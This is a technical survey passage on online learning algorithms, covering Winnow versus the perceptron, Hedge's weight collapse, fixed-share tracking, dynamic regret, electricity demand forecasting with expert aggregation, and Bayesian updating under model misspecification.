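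The straight-line approximation can also cause an overreaction. Kivinen and Warmuth describe a learner that mixes two constant forecasts, 0 and 1, when the outcome is ½ in every round. The loss is the relative entropy between outcome and prediction, which has no upper limit. Equal weights would give zero loss. But if the second forecast has a weight of 0.001, the slope of the loss is about −500, and at η = 0.1 a single update lifts that weight to within $10^{-18}$ of 1. The slope there is even steeper in the other direction, so the next update sends the weight back to almost 0, and the swings continue. Kivinen and Warmuth believe that computing the exact minimum would work better for such losses, but they have no results to show it.

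### Finding a few relevant features

Suppose a spam filter checks which of $N$ words a message contains, and a message is spam exactly when it contains at least one of $k$ telltale words, which the filter has to learn. Two classic algorithms for this kind of task are the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, and Winnow, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. Both keep one weight per word, add up the weights of the words in the message, and predict spam if the sum reaches a threshold. They update only after a mistake, and only the weights of the words in that message. The perceptron adds a constant to each of these weights after missing a spam message and subtracts it after a false alarm. Winnow multiplies or divides them by a constant instead.

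Take 10,000 words, 10 of them telltale. Let Winnow start with every weight at 1, use a threshold of 10,000, and double or halve the weights. Two observations limit its mistakes:

1. Every missed spam message contains a telltale word, and that word's weight doubles. False alarms never halve it, because legitimate messages contain no telltale words. After 14 doublings the weight exceeds the threshold by itself, so Winnow misses at most 10 × 14 = 140 spam messages.
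2. A missed spam message adds less than 10,000 to the total weight, because the weights that double added up to less than the threshold. A false alarm removes at least 5,000. The total starts at 10,000 and stays positive, which leaves room for at most 281 false alarms.

That makes at most 421 mistakes, however many messages arrive. Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer (1997) report in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow* that with settings chosen for $k$, the number of mistakes is of order $k+k\log(N/k)$, and that no algorithm can beat this by more than a constant factor. In the example, $k\log_2(N/k)$ is about 100. A version with explicit constants, $3.9\,k\ln N+1.6$, gives 361.

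The perceptron can do far worse. According to Kivinen and Warmuth's *Additive Versus Exponentiated Gradient Updates for Linear Prediction*, an adversary can force it to make on the order of $N-k$ mistakes, which is 9,990 here. Kivinen and colleagues raise this bound to $2k(N-k+1)$, or nearly 200,000 mistakes, for the basic perceptron with all weights starting at zero. They also show that more sophisticated additive rules help only to a limited extent. An adversary can force at least $(N+k-1)/2$ mistakes on any algorithm whose weights are always its starting weights plus some combination of past examples, at least when $N-k+1$ is a power of two.

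In their proof, the adversary prepares pairs of messages, one spam and one not. Both messages in a pair overlap equally with each earlier message. An additive learner that started from zero weights gives both the same score, because its weights are a combination of earlier messages. It must therefore classify both the same way, and the adversary sends the one it gets wrong.

Kivinen and colleagues also tested the two algorithms on random data, without an adversary. With 20 relevant features, increasing the total from 200 to 400 had very little effect on the number of mistakes Winnow made over 6,000 rounds, but it increased the perceptron's mistakes much more. They had tuned the perceptron on similar data, but took Winnow's settings from theory. When half of the features were relevant, the perceptron made fewer mistakes than Winnow.

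With a very large η, Winnow permanently drops every feature that appears in a negative example. On clean data, this would have reversed that second result, giving Winnow somewhat fewer mistakes than the perceptron. Kivinen and colleagues decided against a very large η because the algorithm would be "extremely sensitive to noise". In the spam filter, one mislabelled spam message would permanently remove every telltale word in it. The damage is limited at the moderate setting behind the bound of 361, where the bound rises by 3.4 for every feature value that would have to change to make a label correct. A mislabelled spam message with three telltale words therefore adds about 10 to the bound.

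### When many features matter

Kivinen and Warmuth (1997) make the same comparison for numerical predictions. EG's weights are positive and add up to 1, so it can only predict a weighted average of its features. To remove this restriction, their variant EG± enters each feature twice, once with its sign reversed, and scales the weights to a total chosen in advance.

Suppose some fixed weights $u$ predict every outcome exactly. With suitable learning rates, the total squared error is then at most

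$$\Big(\sum_i u_i^2\Big)\max_t\sum_i x_{t,i}^2\quad\text{for gradient descent,}$$

$$2\Big(\sum_i|u_i|\Big)^2\max_{t,i}x_{t,i}^2\;\ln 2N\quad\text{for EG±,}$$

where $x_{t,i}$ is the value of feature $i$ in round $t$. An irrelevant feature makes the sum of squared features larger, which hurts gradient descent, but it affects EG± only through the logarithm. Relevant features have the opposite effect. If $k$ features have weights of 1 or −1, the first factor is $k$ for gradient descent and $k^2$ for EG±.

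Simulations agreed with the theory. The table uses a slightly tighter form of the EG± bound, with the actual relative entropy in place of $\ln 2N$.

| Features | Relevant features | Bound for gradient descent | Bound for EG± | Smaller loss in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, random between −1 and 1 | 3 | 300 | 76 | EG± |
| 100, random between −1 and 1 | About 25 | 2,500 | 2,599 | Roughly equal |
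| 20, only one non-zero in each round | 20 | 20 | 555 | Gradient descent |

With three relevant features, gradient descent's actual loss was well above the upper bound on EG±'s loss. Adding moderate noise to the outcomes did not change the ranking. EG± also did better when Kivinen and Warmuth expanded 8 inputs into 256 products, of which only three mattered, so its advantage did not depend on the features being independent.

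The last row shows why multiplicative updates can be slow. Every feature has a true weight of 1, and each round reveals one weight. Gradient descent sets that weight to 1 in the same round, so it predicts perfectly after round 20. EG± has to spread a total weight of 20 over the features, and the safe learning rate for such a large total is so small that the first update moves the first weight from 0 to only about 0.05.

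Kivinen and Warmuth openly favour EG± and consider problems with few relevant features more natural, but all their data were artificial. They also calculated both algorithms' learning rates from the true weights, which are unknown in practice. The experiments therefore compare the two updates close to their best performance, but don't show how often real problems suit either one.

### Additive steps that multiply

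*Winnowing with Gradient Descent* (Warmuth, 2020), a talk on joint work with Ehsan Amid, shows that the contrast between gradient descent and multiplicative updates depends on which numbers the learner adjusts. The test problem has 128 features with values of 1 or −1, and the outcome equals one of them. The examples are orthogonal, meaning that the products of any two examples' corresponding features add up to zero. After half of the examples, ordinary gradient descent still has half its initial average loss, while the number of examples that multiplicative updates need grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

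Gradient descent solves the problem efficiently, however, if each weight $w_i$ is written as $u_i^2$ and the learner adjusts $u_i$. The gradient with respect to $u_i$ is $2u_ig_i$, so the step becomes

$$u'_i=u_i-2\eta u_ig_i=u_i(1-2\eta g_i)$$

Subtracting a multiple of $u_i$ from $u_i$ is the same as multiplying it by a factor. In Warmuth's simulation, the result looked identical to that of a true multiplicative update. In his talk, he also reports the same regret bounds for several such pairs of algorithms. This disproved an earlier conjecture that the problem would stay hard for every neural network trained with gradient descent. The method also shares the drawback of multiplicative updates, since $u_i$ takes very small steps when it is close to zero and cannot move when it is exactly zero.

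### Fast growth and slow recovery

In *The Blessing and the Curse of the Multiplicative Updates*, Warmuth (2010) describes how the same updates both help and harm the learner. Good parameters grow exponentially, so the learner finds them very fast (the "blessing"), but the updates also "wipe out parameters too quickly" (the "curse").

Suppose 10,000 experts start with equal weights, and one has a loss of 0 every round while the others have a loss of 1. At η = 1, Hedge raises the good expert's weight from 0.0001 to 0.69 in ten rounds. After another ten rounds, the other 9,999 experts together hold 0.00002 of the weight. This does no harm if they are useless, but Hedge would cut their weights just as much if they had only had a bad spell.

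With two experts, one that has fallen 10 losses behind its rival has a weight of

$$\frac{e^{-10}}{1+e^{-10}}\approx0.000045$$

at η = 1. Suppose the rival now breaks down and loses 1 in every round, while the neglected expert loses 0. It takes ten rounds for their total losses to become equal, and Hedge loses 9.5 in that time. A lower rate keeps the alternative alive but makes it slower to find a good expert in the first place.

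| η | Rounds until one perfect expert among 10,000 has half the weight | Weight of an expert 10 losses behind its only rival | Hedge's loss while that expert catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.000045 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 93 | 0.27 | 6.3 |

Hedge's lag in switching experts grows with the length of the stable period. An expert that has fallen 500 losses behind needs 500 rounds in which only its failing rival incurs a loss to draw level, and at η = 1 Hedge keeps most of its weight on the rival for nearly all of them.

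Hedge's weights never reach zero in exact arithmetic, but a computer can round them to zero. At η = 1, this happens in the usual 64-bit number format when an expert is about 745 losses behind. If the program stores only the weights, that weight then stays at zero however well the expert later performs. A program avoids this problem if it stores total losses and computes the weights afresh, as AdaHedge does.

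Some simplified updates bring weights to zero much sooner. One approximates the factor $e^{-\eta\ell}$ by $1-\eta\ell$ to avoid computing an exponential. At η = 1, a single loss of 1 permanently eliminates an expert under this update. For a similar approximation of EG, Kivinen and Warmuth recommend limiting the learning rate to keep every weight positive, although zero weights caused no real problem in their preliminary experiments.

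### The comparison with natural selection

Warmuth compares these updates to evolution, with the weights as the concentrations of species and the factors as their survival rates. If one species has a survival rate of 0.9 per generation and another has 0.8, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of 1.125 each generation. Starting from equal numbers, the first outnumbers the second by about 130,000 to one after 100 generations. In a population of 100,000, that leaves less than one individual of the second species, which corresponds to a weight that rounds to zero.

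Warmuth describes a multiplicative update carried out in a test tube. In his selection procedure for RNA, each strand represents a model and the surviving concentrations follow Bayes' rule, the simplest multiplicative update. A litre contains about $10^{20}$ different strands according to his 2010 abstract, or $10^{15}$ according to another version of it from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Either number is far more than a computer could store as separate weights.

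Earlier results showed that standard mathematical models of evolution amount to a close variant of multiplicative updates, applied to games where all players share the same payoff. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras, 2020) builds on these results.

The remedies that Warmuth describes are meant to keep the algorithm robust when the data change over time and to stop the currently good parameters from taking over. Weight sharing, which returns a little weight to every expert in each round, serves both purposes. Warmuth adds that nature uses some similar methods and has "some additional tricks". Mutation, for instance, can bring back variants that selection has removed, whereas plain Hedge cannot restore a weight once it is zero.

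## Tracking a target that changes

Weight sharing, one of the remedies Warmuth describes for multiplicative updates, lets a learner return to experts whose weight has collapsed. It also adds some loss in every round in which nothing changes, because some weight stays on bad experts. The right amount of sharing depends on how often the best expert changes, which nobody knows in advance. Choosing a learning rate for gradient descent involves the same tradeoff.

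### Comparing a learner with a moving target

Ordinary regret is a poor measure of tracking. Suppose expert A is perfect for 1,000 rounds and always wrong for the next 1,000, while expert B does the reverse. Each loses 1,000, so a learner that also loses 1,000 has no regret, even though switching from A to B at the right time would have avoided every loss.

Switching regret compares the learner with the best sequence of experts that changes at most $m$ times:

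$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t-\min_{k_1,\dots,k_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,k_t}$$

where the minimum covers only sequences with at most $m$ switches. With $m=1$, the comparison sequence in the example loses nothing.

For learners with numerical parameters, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Switching to Dynamic Regret*, define dynamic regret as the learner's total loss minus that of any sequence of parameters $u_1,\dots,u_T$. If the sequence could jump to the minimum of every new loss, no learner could keep up, so the bounds grow with its path length

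$$P_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|$$

A target that moves by 0.01 each round for 10,000 rounds has a path length of about 100, and so does a target that stays fixed except for ten jumps of size 10.

The third measure, strongly adaptive regret, needs no comparison sequence. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) defines it for each length τ as the largest ordinary regret over any τ consecutive rounds. An algorithm is strongly adaptive if, for every τ, this value is as low as the best guarantee for a game of only τ rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. An older, weaker notion used a single bound for intervals of all lengths. In many problems that bound cannot be lower than order $\sqrt{T}$, where T is the total number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, which is useless as a bound for an interval of 100 rounds.

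### Fixed share

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced the fixed-share algorithm in 1998. It adds one step to Hedge:

1. Update the weights as Hedge does, which gives $\bar w_{t,k}$.
2. Take a fraction α of the total weight and divide it equally among all $K$ experts.

$$w_{t+1,k}=(1-\alpha)\,\bar w_{t,k}+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

No weight can fall below α/K, and α = 0 gives plain Hedge.

Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, explain the rule as a shortcut for running Hedge with every possible sequence of experts treated as a single expert. Each sequence's starting weight is the probability that a random process would generate it. The process picks the first expert at random, then in each later round keeps the current expert with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws again from all $K$. There are $K^T$ sequences,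 too many to store, but the two steps above produce the same predictions.

The regret bound follows from this picture, since Hedge's regret against any expert is at most $\ln(1/\text{starting weight})/\eta+\eta T/8$. For losses between 0 and 1 and a sequence with $m$ switches, this gives

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[(m+1)\ln K+m\ln\frac1\alpha+(T-m-1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big]+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

Inside the brackets, each switch adds $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and each round without a switch adds about α, so the best α is close to $m/T$. With two experts, 2,000 rounds and one switch, the best settings are α = 0.0005 and η = 0.2, which limit the switching regret to 100. Hedge's regret bound against a single fixed expert over the same period is 26.

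Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, give the general order as $\sqrt{Tm\ln(KT)}$. The order drops to $m\ln(KT)$ for mixable losses, a class of curved losses that includes squared error on a bounded range.

### One reversal at four sharing rates

In the example with A and B, the trade-off is easy to compute exactly. The table uses η = 1.

| α | Loss in the first 1,000 rounds | Rounds after the reversal until B has at least half the weight | Loss in the second 1,000 rounds |
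|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Hedge) | 1.0 | 1,000 | 999.5 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 | 7 | 8.1 |
| 0.01 | 8.8 | 5 | 12.9 |
| 0.1 | 77.5 | 3 | 79.2 |

At α = 0.01, B's weight settles at 0.0079 during the first phase, slightly above its floor of 0.005, and the learner loses 0.0079 per round as a result. When the roles reverse, B's weight nearly triples each round at first and overtakes A's within five rounds.

Recovery time depends on the logarithm of α, while the premium is roughly proportional to α itself. Cutting α from 0.01 to 0.001 removes about 90% of the premium but adds only two rounds to the recovery. Another version of the algorithm gives the shared weight only to the other experts. With two experts and α = 0.01, its premium is 0.016 a round, or about 16 over the first phase, and it recovers in four rounds instead of five.

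With a single reversal, 0.001 is the best of these rates. If reversals came regularly, 0.001 would still be best when they were more than about 330 rounds apart. Between about 36 and 330 rounds apart, 0.01 would be best, and for shorter gaps, 0.1 would be.

The example has no noise, which makes the high learning rate look better than it would on noisy data. If A did badly for five rounds in a row by chance, the weights would move exactly as far as in the first five rounds of a real reversal.

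### Why Hedge cannot track at any learning rate

A lower rate would not have rescued Hedge. With a constant rate, its mix losses add up to

$$-\frac1\eta\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_k e^{-\eta L_{T,k}}\Big)$$

The average inside the logarithm cannot exceed its largest term, which belongs to the best expert, so the total mix loss is at least that expert's loss $L^*$. Hedge's loss is never below its mix loss, so Hedge with a constant rate cannot beat the best fixed expert on any sequence, however easy the sequence is to track.

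Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi (2021), in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*, extend this kind of result, which others had proved for fixed rates, to rates that change over time. For Hedge with a rate of $\sqrt{(\ln K)/t}$, they prove

$$R_T\;\ge\;-\tfrac12\sqrt{T\ln K}$$

In the reversal example, the best fixed expert loses 1,000 and the right-hand side is −19, so this version of Hedge must lose at least 981, while the sequence with one switch loses nothing. This version also cannot have low regret on every interval, because low regret in both halves would mean a small total loss, which contradicts that lower bound.

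The result covers a large family of algorithms that choose, in each round, the point with the smallest sum of past loss and a penalty. The family includes Follow-the-Leader and several methods that set their learning rates from the data. Such methods adapt to how hard it is to find the best fixed expert, which doesn't help when no fixed expert is good.

An important exception is an algorithm that replaces each curved loss with a straight-line approximation, as many practical methods do. Its regret can be negative by an amount proportional to $T$, and Guzmán and colleagues give a simple example.

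Hedge's inability to beat the best expert is also useful in work on fairness. Suppose every expert performs about equally well on two groups of people, and a separate copy of Hedge runs on each group. Each copy's loss can't be much higher or lower than the best expert's, so Hedge can't serve one group much better than the other. Avrim Blum and colleagues showed this for Hedge with a known number of rounds, and Guzmán and colleagues extend it to runs of unknown length.

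### Low regret on every interval

Fixed share does have a guarantee on intervals, but its settings suit one length at a time. Jun and Ohn prove a bound that, for losses between 0 and 1, limits the regret on any interval of $n$ rounds to

$$\eta n+\frac{\ln(K/\alpha)+2n\alpha}{\eta}$$

With two experts and settings tuned for 1,000 rounds (α = 0.001 and η = 0.098), the regret on any interval of 1,000 rounds is at most 196. On an interval of 100 rounds, the same settings give a limit of 89, not much less than the 100 the learner could lose by being wrong every time.

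Daniely and colleagues cover all lengths at once by running many copies of an ordinary algorithm. They divide time into consecutive blocks of length 1, and separately into blocks of length 2, 4, 8 and so on, and start a fresh copy at the beginning of every block. A controller weights the running copies by their recent performance, using a higher learning rate for copies on short blocks, and follows one copy chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. After a change, a recently started copy is not slowed by outdated data.

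The proof first bounds the regret on each block, then splits an arbitrary interval into blocks whose lengths shrink exponentially towards both ends. The regrets of these blocks therefore add up to a small multiple of the largest regret. The method needs little computation because it runs only 10 copies at round 1,000 and 20 at round 1,000,000.

With Hedge as the ordinary algorithm, the regret on an interval of $n$ rounds ending at round $s$ is of order $(\sqrt{\ln K}+\ln s)\sqrt n$. But the constants are large, and one term of the bound, $40\ln(s+1)\sqrt n$, exceeds $n$ until the interval is about 250,000 rounds long. The theorem shows that strong adaptivity is possible and how regret scales, but it gives no useful guarantee for a year of daily forecasts. It also requires full feedback, and Daniely and colleagues prove that no algorithm can be strongly adaptive if it receives only the loss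 of its own choice.

### Drift against noise

Suppose a learner estimates a temperature from noisy readings $z_t$ by gradient descent on half the squared error. Each update moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards the latest reading:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,x_t+\eta\,z_t$$

If the true value rises by $v$ each round and the readings have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the estimate ends up lagging by $v/\eta$. It also fluctuates at random, with variance $\eta\sigma^2/(2-\eta)$. For $v=0.01$ and σ = 1:

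| η | Lag | Standard deviation of the random error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.005 |
| 0.074 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.334 |

The best rate is roughly $(2v/\sigma)^{2/3}$, which rises with faster drift and falls with more noise. If the temperature were constant, a rate of $1/(t+1)$ would be ideal, since it makes the estimate the average of all readings so far. After 1,000 rounds of drift, however, that average has a random error of only 0.03 degrees but lags the temperature by 5 degrees. Keeping up with steady drift requires a rate that doesn't shrink to zero, so some noise always remains in the estimate.

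In 2023, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, in *Online robust non-stationary estimation*, analysed this conflict for a version of gradient descent that limits the size of each gradient. They add up the distances between the estimate and the true parameter, and use a constant rate proportional to $T^{-a}$. On clean data whose noise has light tails, the total distance is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

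$$T^a\,\Phi_T+\sqrt{T^{1+a}\,\Phi_T}+T^{1-a/2}$$

where $\Phi_T$ is the total distance the true parameter travels. The first two terms come from drift and the last from noise. At $a=0$ the rate stays constant however long the run, and the noise term grows like $T$. At $a=1$ the noise term is only $\sqrt T$, but even a fixed amount of drift costs order $T$. Values in between keep the total below order $T$ if the drift is limited. Balancing the terms for a fixed amount of drift gives $a=1/2$ and a total of order $T^{3/4}$, and more drift calls for a smaller $a$.

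Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy also prove that an exponent below 1 is necessary. They construct a stream whose drift grows only like $\log T$, but where the total distance is at least $T/3$ with the rate $1/(t+1)$. In their simulations of 10,000 rounds, the best $a$ fell as drift increased, as the theory predicts. They leave open how to choose $a$ without knowing the amount of drift.

For convex losses in general, Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama (2025), in *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses*, recall a classic bound on gradient descent's dynamic regret, of order

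$$\frac{1+P_T}{\eta}+\eta T$$

The best learning rate η is of order $\sqrt{(1+P_T)/T}$ and gives regret of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. No algorithm can improve on that order. The path length $P_T$ is normally unknown, but a method from 2018 works without it by running copies of the algorithm with different learning rates and combining them.

Tracking adds less regret when the losses are curved, like the squared error. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* explains this by replacing the moving target with one that stays put most of the time and jumps whenever it is about ε away from the original. The replacement makes at most $P_T/\varepsilon$ jumps, and each adds only a logarithmic amount to the regret of an algorithm with low switching regret. But the replacement is off by up to ε in every round, which can add order $T\varepsilon$ to the loss. Choosing ε to balance the two gives a regret of about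 $\sqrt{TP_T}$.

The improvement comes from choosing the jumps at random so that the replacement is right on average. For smooth losses, first-order errors then cancel, and only order $T\varepsilon^2$ remains. Balancing this against $P_T/\varepsilon$ gives a regret of order

$$T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}$$

apart from logarithms, which is the best possible order. The random sequence exists only in the proof, so the learner never has to generate it. In the temperature example, the total squared error at the best η grows in the same way.

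Fixed share can achieve this order too, without needing to know the path length. Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama apply it to a probability distribution over all parameter values, with a sharing rate of $1/T$. Their bound has an extra factor equal to the number of parameters, down from that number to the power 10/3 in earlier work. However, their method can take much longer to compute than gradient descent.

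### Forecasting electricity demand

Devaine and colleagues tested fixed share on two sets of electricity data from the French provider EDF. The Slovak set has 35 experts, and the study used its data for one hour a day over three years, with a median demand of 703 megawatts. The French set has 24 experts and half-hourly demand on 320 days, with a median of 56 gigawatts. Some experts give no forecast at times, such as near public holidays, so the algorithms divide the weight among the active ones.

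Each algorithm has two versions. The basic version scores each expert by its own squared error. The gradient version scores each expert by its component of the gradient of the learner's loss, as exponentiated gradient does, and so competes with the best fixed blend of experts. The table gives root mean square errors, first for the best constant settings in hindsight and then for settings chosen during the run from past data.

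| Algorithm | Slovak, hindsight (MW) | Slovak, past data (MW) | French, hindsight (GW) | French, past data (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 30.5 | 30.7 | 0.718 | 0.724 |
| Hedge, gradient version | 28.2 | 28.4 | 0.629 | 0.640 |
| Fixed share | 27.0 | 27.8 | 0.632 | 0.658 |
| Fixed share, gradient version | 27.2 | 28.5 | 0.598 | 0.623 |

For comparison, equal weights gave errors of 31.1 and 0.724, and the best fixed blend in hindsight gave 29.2 and 0.683, though the second figure, for the French data, is given as 0.696 in the article's text. A sequence of experts with up to 50 well-chosen switches would have reached 23.1 and 0.534, so there was a lot to gain from tracking.

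Sharing clearly improved basic Hedge in both countries, but its advantage over the gradient version of Hedge was much smaller. With settings chosen from past data, the better version of fixed share reduced the error by about 2% in Slovakia and 3% in France. Fixed share has two settings to choose instead of one, and it lost more accuracy than Hedge when the settings had to be chosen without hindsight.

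The learning rates from theory were too small to perform well. On the French data they were around $10^{-6}$, and at that rate every algorithm without sharing was practically the same as using equal weights. The gradient version of Hedge did best at rates of 0.02 and above. On the Slovak data, theory gave this version a rate of $2\times10^{-8}$, but the best rate tested was about 5,000 times higher.

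Much of the gap comes from the assumed range of the losses. The formula allows for a Slovak forecast that misses by 1,020 megawatts, the upper limit on demand, which would give a squared error of about a million. Actual squared errors were typically around 900. Devaine and colleagues report that established methods for adjusting the rate during the run also did poorly, but they give no figures.

To choose settings from past data, the researchers ran copies of an algorithm with many different settings and always used the copy with the smallest total loss so far. This is Follow-the-Leader applied to the settings, and it has no performance guarantee. It worked well on these data, and the selected rates eventually settled into a narrow range.

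The French forecasts also show how quickly tracked weights can go out of date. EDF required all forecasts for the next 24 hours at noon, so the weights could be updated with new outcomes only once a day. Fixed share was clearly more accurate than the best fixed blend from noon to 9 p.m., but slightly less accurate from 6 a.m. to noon, the last hours of the forecast. Devaine and colleagues suggest an extra update around midnight. They found no sign that the good averages hid occasional disasters, since the algorithms made large errors less often than the best expert or the best fixed blend did.

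### Where the shared weight goes

Fixed share gives every expert the same amount of the shared weight, including experts that have never predicted well. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) replaces the fixed settings with a small neural network, a Transformer. After each round, the network uses the experts' recent losses to set the learning rate, the sharing rate $\rho_t$ and the distribution $q_t$ that divides the shared weight among the experts. It makes no forecasts itself.

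A switch to expert $k$ adds $\ln(1/\rho_t)+\ln(1/q_t(k))$, divided by η, to the regret bound. With 100 experts and equal sharing, the second logarithm is 4.6. If the network gives half the shared weight to the right expert, it falls to 0.7. Favoring the wrong expert increases it, but Hu limits the increase by always spreading a small part of the shared weight evenly.

Hu computes the best sequence of experts on past data and trains the network to predict the switches between experts in that sequence. The method had the lowest average dynamic regret on all seven kinds of changing artificial data, and its advantage grew with the number of experts. It also came first on a set of household electricity data, though Hu presents this test as a check on reproducibility, not as evidence of broad success. A network trained on one pattern of change may still predict another poorly.

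Sometimes the best expert keeps returning to a small group, as it might with one model for summer and one for winter. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, recall what this should cost. For $k$ switches among $m$ experts out of $N$, the lowest achievable regret under logarithmic loss is of order

$$m\ln\frac Nm+k\ln m+k\ln\frac Tk$$

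The three terms account for identifying the group, choosing within it at each switch, and locating the switches in time. With 1,000 experts, a group of two and 20 switches in 10,000 rounds, the first two terms add up to 26. Fixed share instead chooses from all 1,000 experts each time, which contributes 145. Locating the switches adds 124 in either case.

Olivier Bousquet and Manfred Warmuth found an efficient algorithm for this in 2002. It distributes the shared weight according to the learner's past weights, so experts that were once good receive more of it.

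Assos and colleagues show that the idea does not carry over fully to learners with $d$ numerical parameters. For exp-concave losses, a class that includes the squared error on a bounded range, treating a fine grid of parameter values as experts gives regret of order $md+k$, ignoring logarithms, but the grid can be exponentially large. Known efficient algorithms learn afresh after every switch and have regret of order $dk$. Assos and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture about finding hidden structure in random hypergraphs is true, no efficient algorithm can in general do substantially better than $k\sqrt d$, even for a group of two. With $d=k=100$ and $m=2$, $md+k$ is 300, $k\sqrt d$ is 1,000 and $dk$ is 10,000.

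### A price on movement

In some applications, changing a decision has its own drawbacks. For example, a data centre that follows demand closely has to keep switching servers on and off. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) penalises the learner in each round for how far it moves from its previous decision, in addition to its ordinary loss.

The SAder algorithm runs copies of gradient descent with different learning rates and combines them using Hedge. It adds each copy's movement to its loss when scoring it, so a copy that moves more must predict better to get the same weight. With a moderate penalty on movement, the dynamic regret including movement is still of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, the same as without the penalty, although the constants are larger.

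Sometimes a learner does best to move straight to its target, without damping. Zhang, He and colleagues also study learners that see the current loss before they move. Suppose the loss rises by at least α for each unit of distance from its minimum. (This α is unrelated to sharing.) A learner that ignores the penalty for moving and goes straight to the minimum then has a total loss, including that penalty, of at most max(1, 2/α) times the lowest possible total, so this strategy is optimal when α is 2 or more. It works because the learner sees the loss exactly, whereas a learner that has to infer its target from noisy observations would also follow the noise.

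### Choosing training data for a language model

*Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed share to decide which examples a language model should train on next. The model has already learned from large amounts of text, and instruction tuning trains it further on instructions and good responses. The value of an example changes as the model learns, so the best way of choosing examples changes too.

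Their method, GAIA, is the learner, and its experts are scoring rules. Each rule scores every training example and gives similar scores to similar texts. At each step, GAIA picks a rule at random according to the weights and draws a batch that favours the examples this rule scores highly. It then measures how useful those examples are, for instance by checking whether training on them would reduce the loss on held-out data. GAIA increases the weights of rules that ranked the batch correctly, then redistributes a fraction α of the total weight equally among all rules.

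On sociology questions from the MMLU benchmark, GAIA was 66.5% accurate, compared with 64.3% for GREATS, the strongest competing method. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 3.75, compared with 4.37 for GREATS. These are averages of three runs, and the reported ranges overlap. On a summarisation task, GAIA learned faster at first but ended with about the same performance as GREATS.

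Wang and colleagues tried sharing rates from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that 0.1 gave the lowest perplexity. They conclude that some sharing is essential, but the test doesn't establish this because they didn't try a rate of zero, which is plain Hedge.

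## Bayesian updating when no model is right

Bayes' rule is Hedge with η fixed at 1 and log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the outcome. With $p_k(y_t)$ for the probability from model $k$, Hedge's update at any η is

$$w_{t+1,k}=\frac{w_{t,k}\,p_k(y_t)^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_{t,j}\,p_j(y_t)^{\eta}}$$

Bayesians call the starting weights $\pi(k)$ the prior and the updated weights the posterior. If one of the models is true and the prior is reasonable, each posterior weight at η = 1 is the probability that its model is true, and updating at any other rate would not make better use of the data.

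Updating with η = 1 has a strong guarantee even if every model is wrong. If the learner forecasts with the weighted average of the models' probabilities, its total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of model $k$ by at most $\ln(1/\pi(k))$, where $\pi(k)$ is the model's prior weight. With 1,000 models of equal prior weight, the learner's loss is at most about 6.9 above the best model's. The guarantee covers only log loss and only the averaged forecast.

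*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews a justification of Bayes' rule that does not require any model to be true. The posterior is the set of weights that minimises the expected total log loss plus the relative entropy to the prior. Exponentiated gradient is based on the same kind of compromise. On stochastic data, the posterior usually settles on the model with the lowest expected log loss.

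That model may be the wrong one for the job. Suppose that every day model A gives a probability of 0.6 to the weather that follows, while model B gives it 0.99 on nine days out of ten and 0.4 on the tenth. B's average log loss is 0.10 and A's is 0.51, so the posterior settles on B. But someone deciding only whether to take an umbrella would be right every day with A and wrong one day in ten with B. A lower η only delays this outcome. The remedy is to replace log loss in the update with the loss that matters, here the number of wrong answers.

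The posterior can also be too narrow. If a learner estimates a mean and assumes a noise variance of 1 when it is really 4, the usual 95% interval contains the true mean only about 67% of the time, however much data arrives. Setting the learning rate η to ¼ widens the interval enough to restore 95% coverage. Jewson notes that a single rate generally can't correct all the intervals in problems with several parameters.

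### Two wrong models of a coin

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) use a coin to show how overconfidence arises. The coin is fair, but one of two models gives heads a probability of 0.2 and the other gives 0.8. Each model has an average log loss of 0.92 per flip, while an equal mix of the two gives the correct probability of 0.5 and has a log loss of 0.69.

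The posterior rarely stays near the equal mix. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 model by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten in more than a third of runs. In those runs, the odds favour one model by at least a million to one, even though neither model is better than the other. At η = 0.1, a difference of ten gives odds of only 4 to 1.

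If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 0.8 model is better and Bayes' rule eventually favors it. But after 50 flips, the worse model is still level or ahead about one time in ten, which would almost never happen if the true probability were 0.8. With many models instead of two, this delay makes some bad model much more likely to lead by luck.

### The regression experiment

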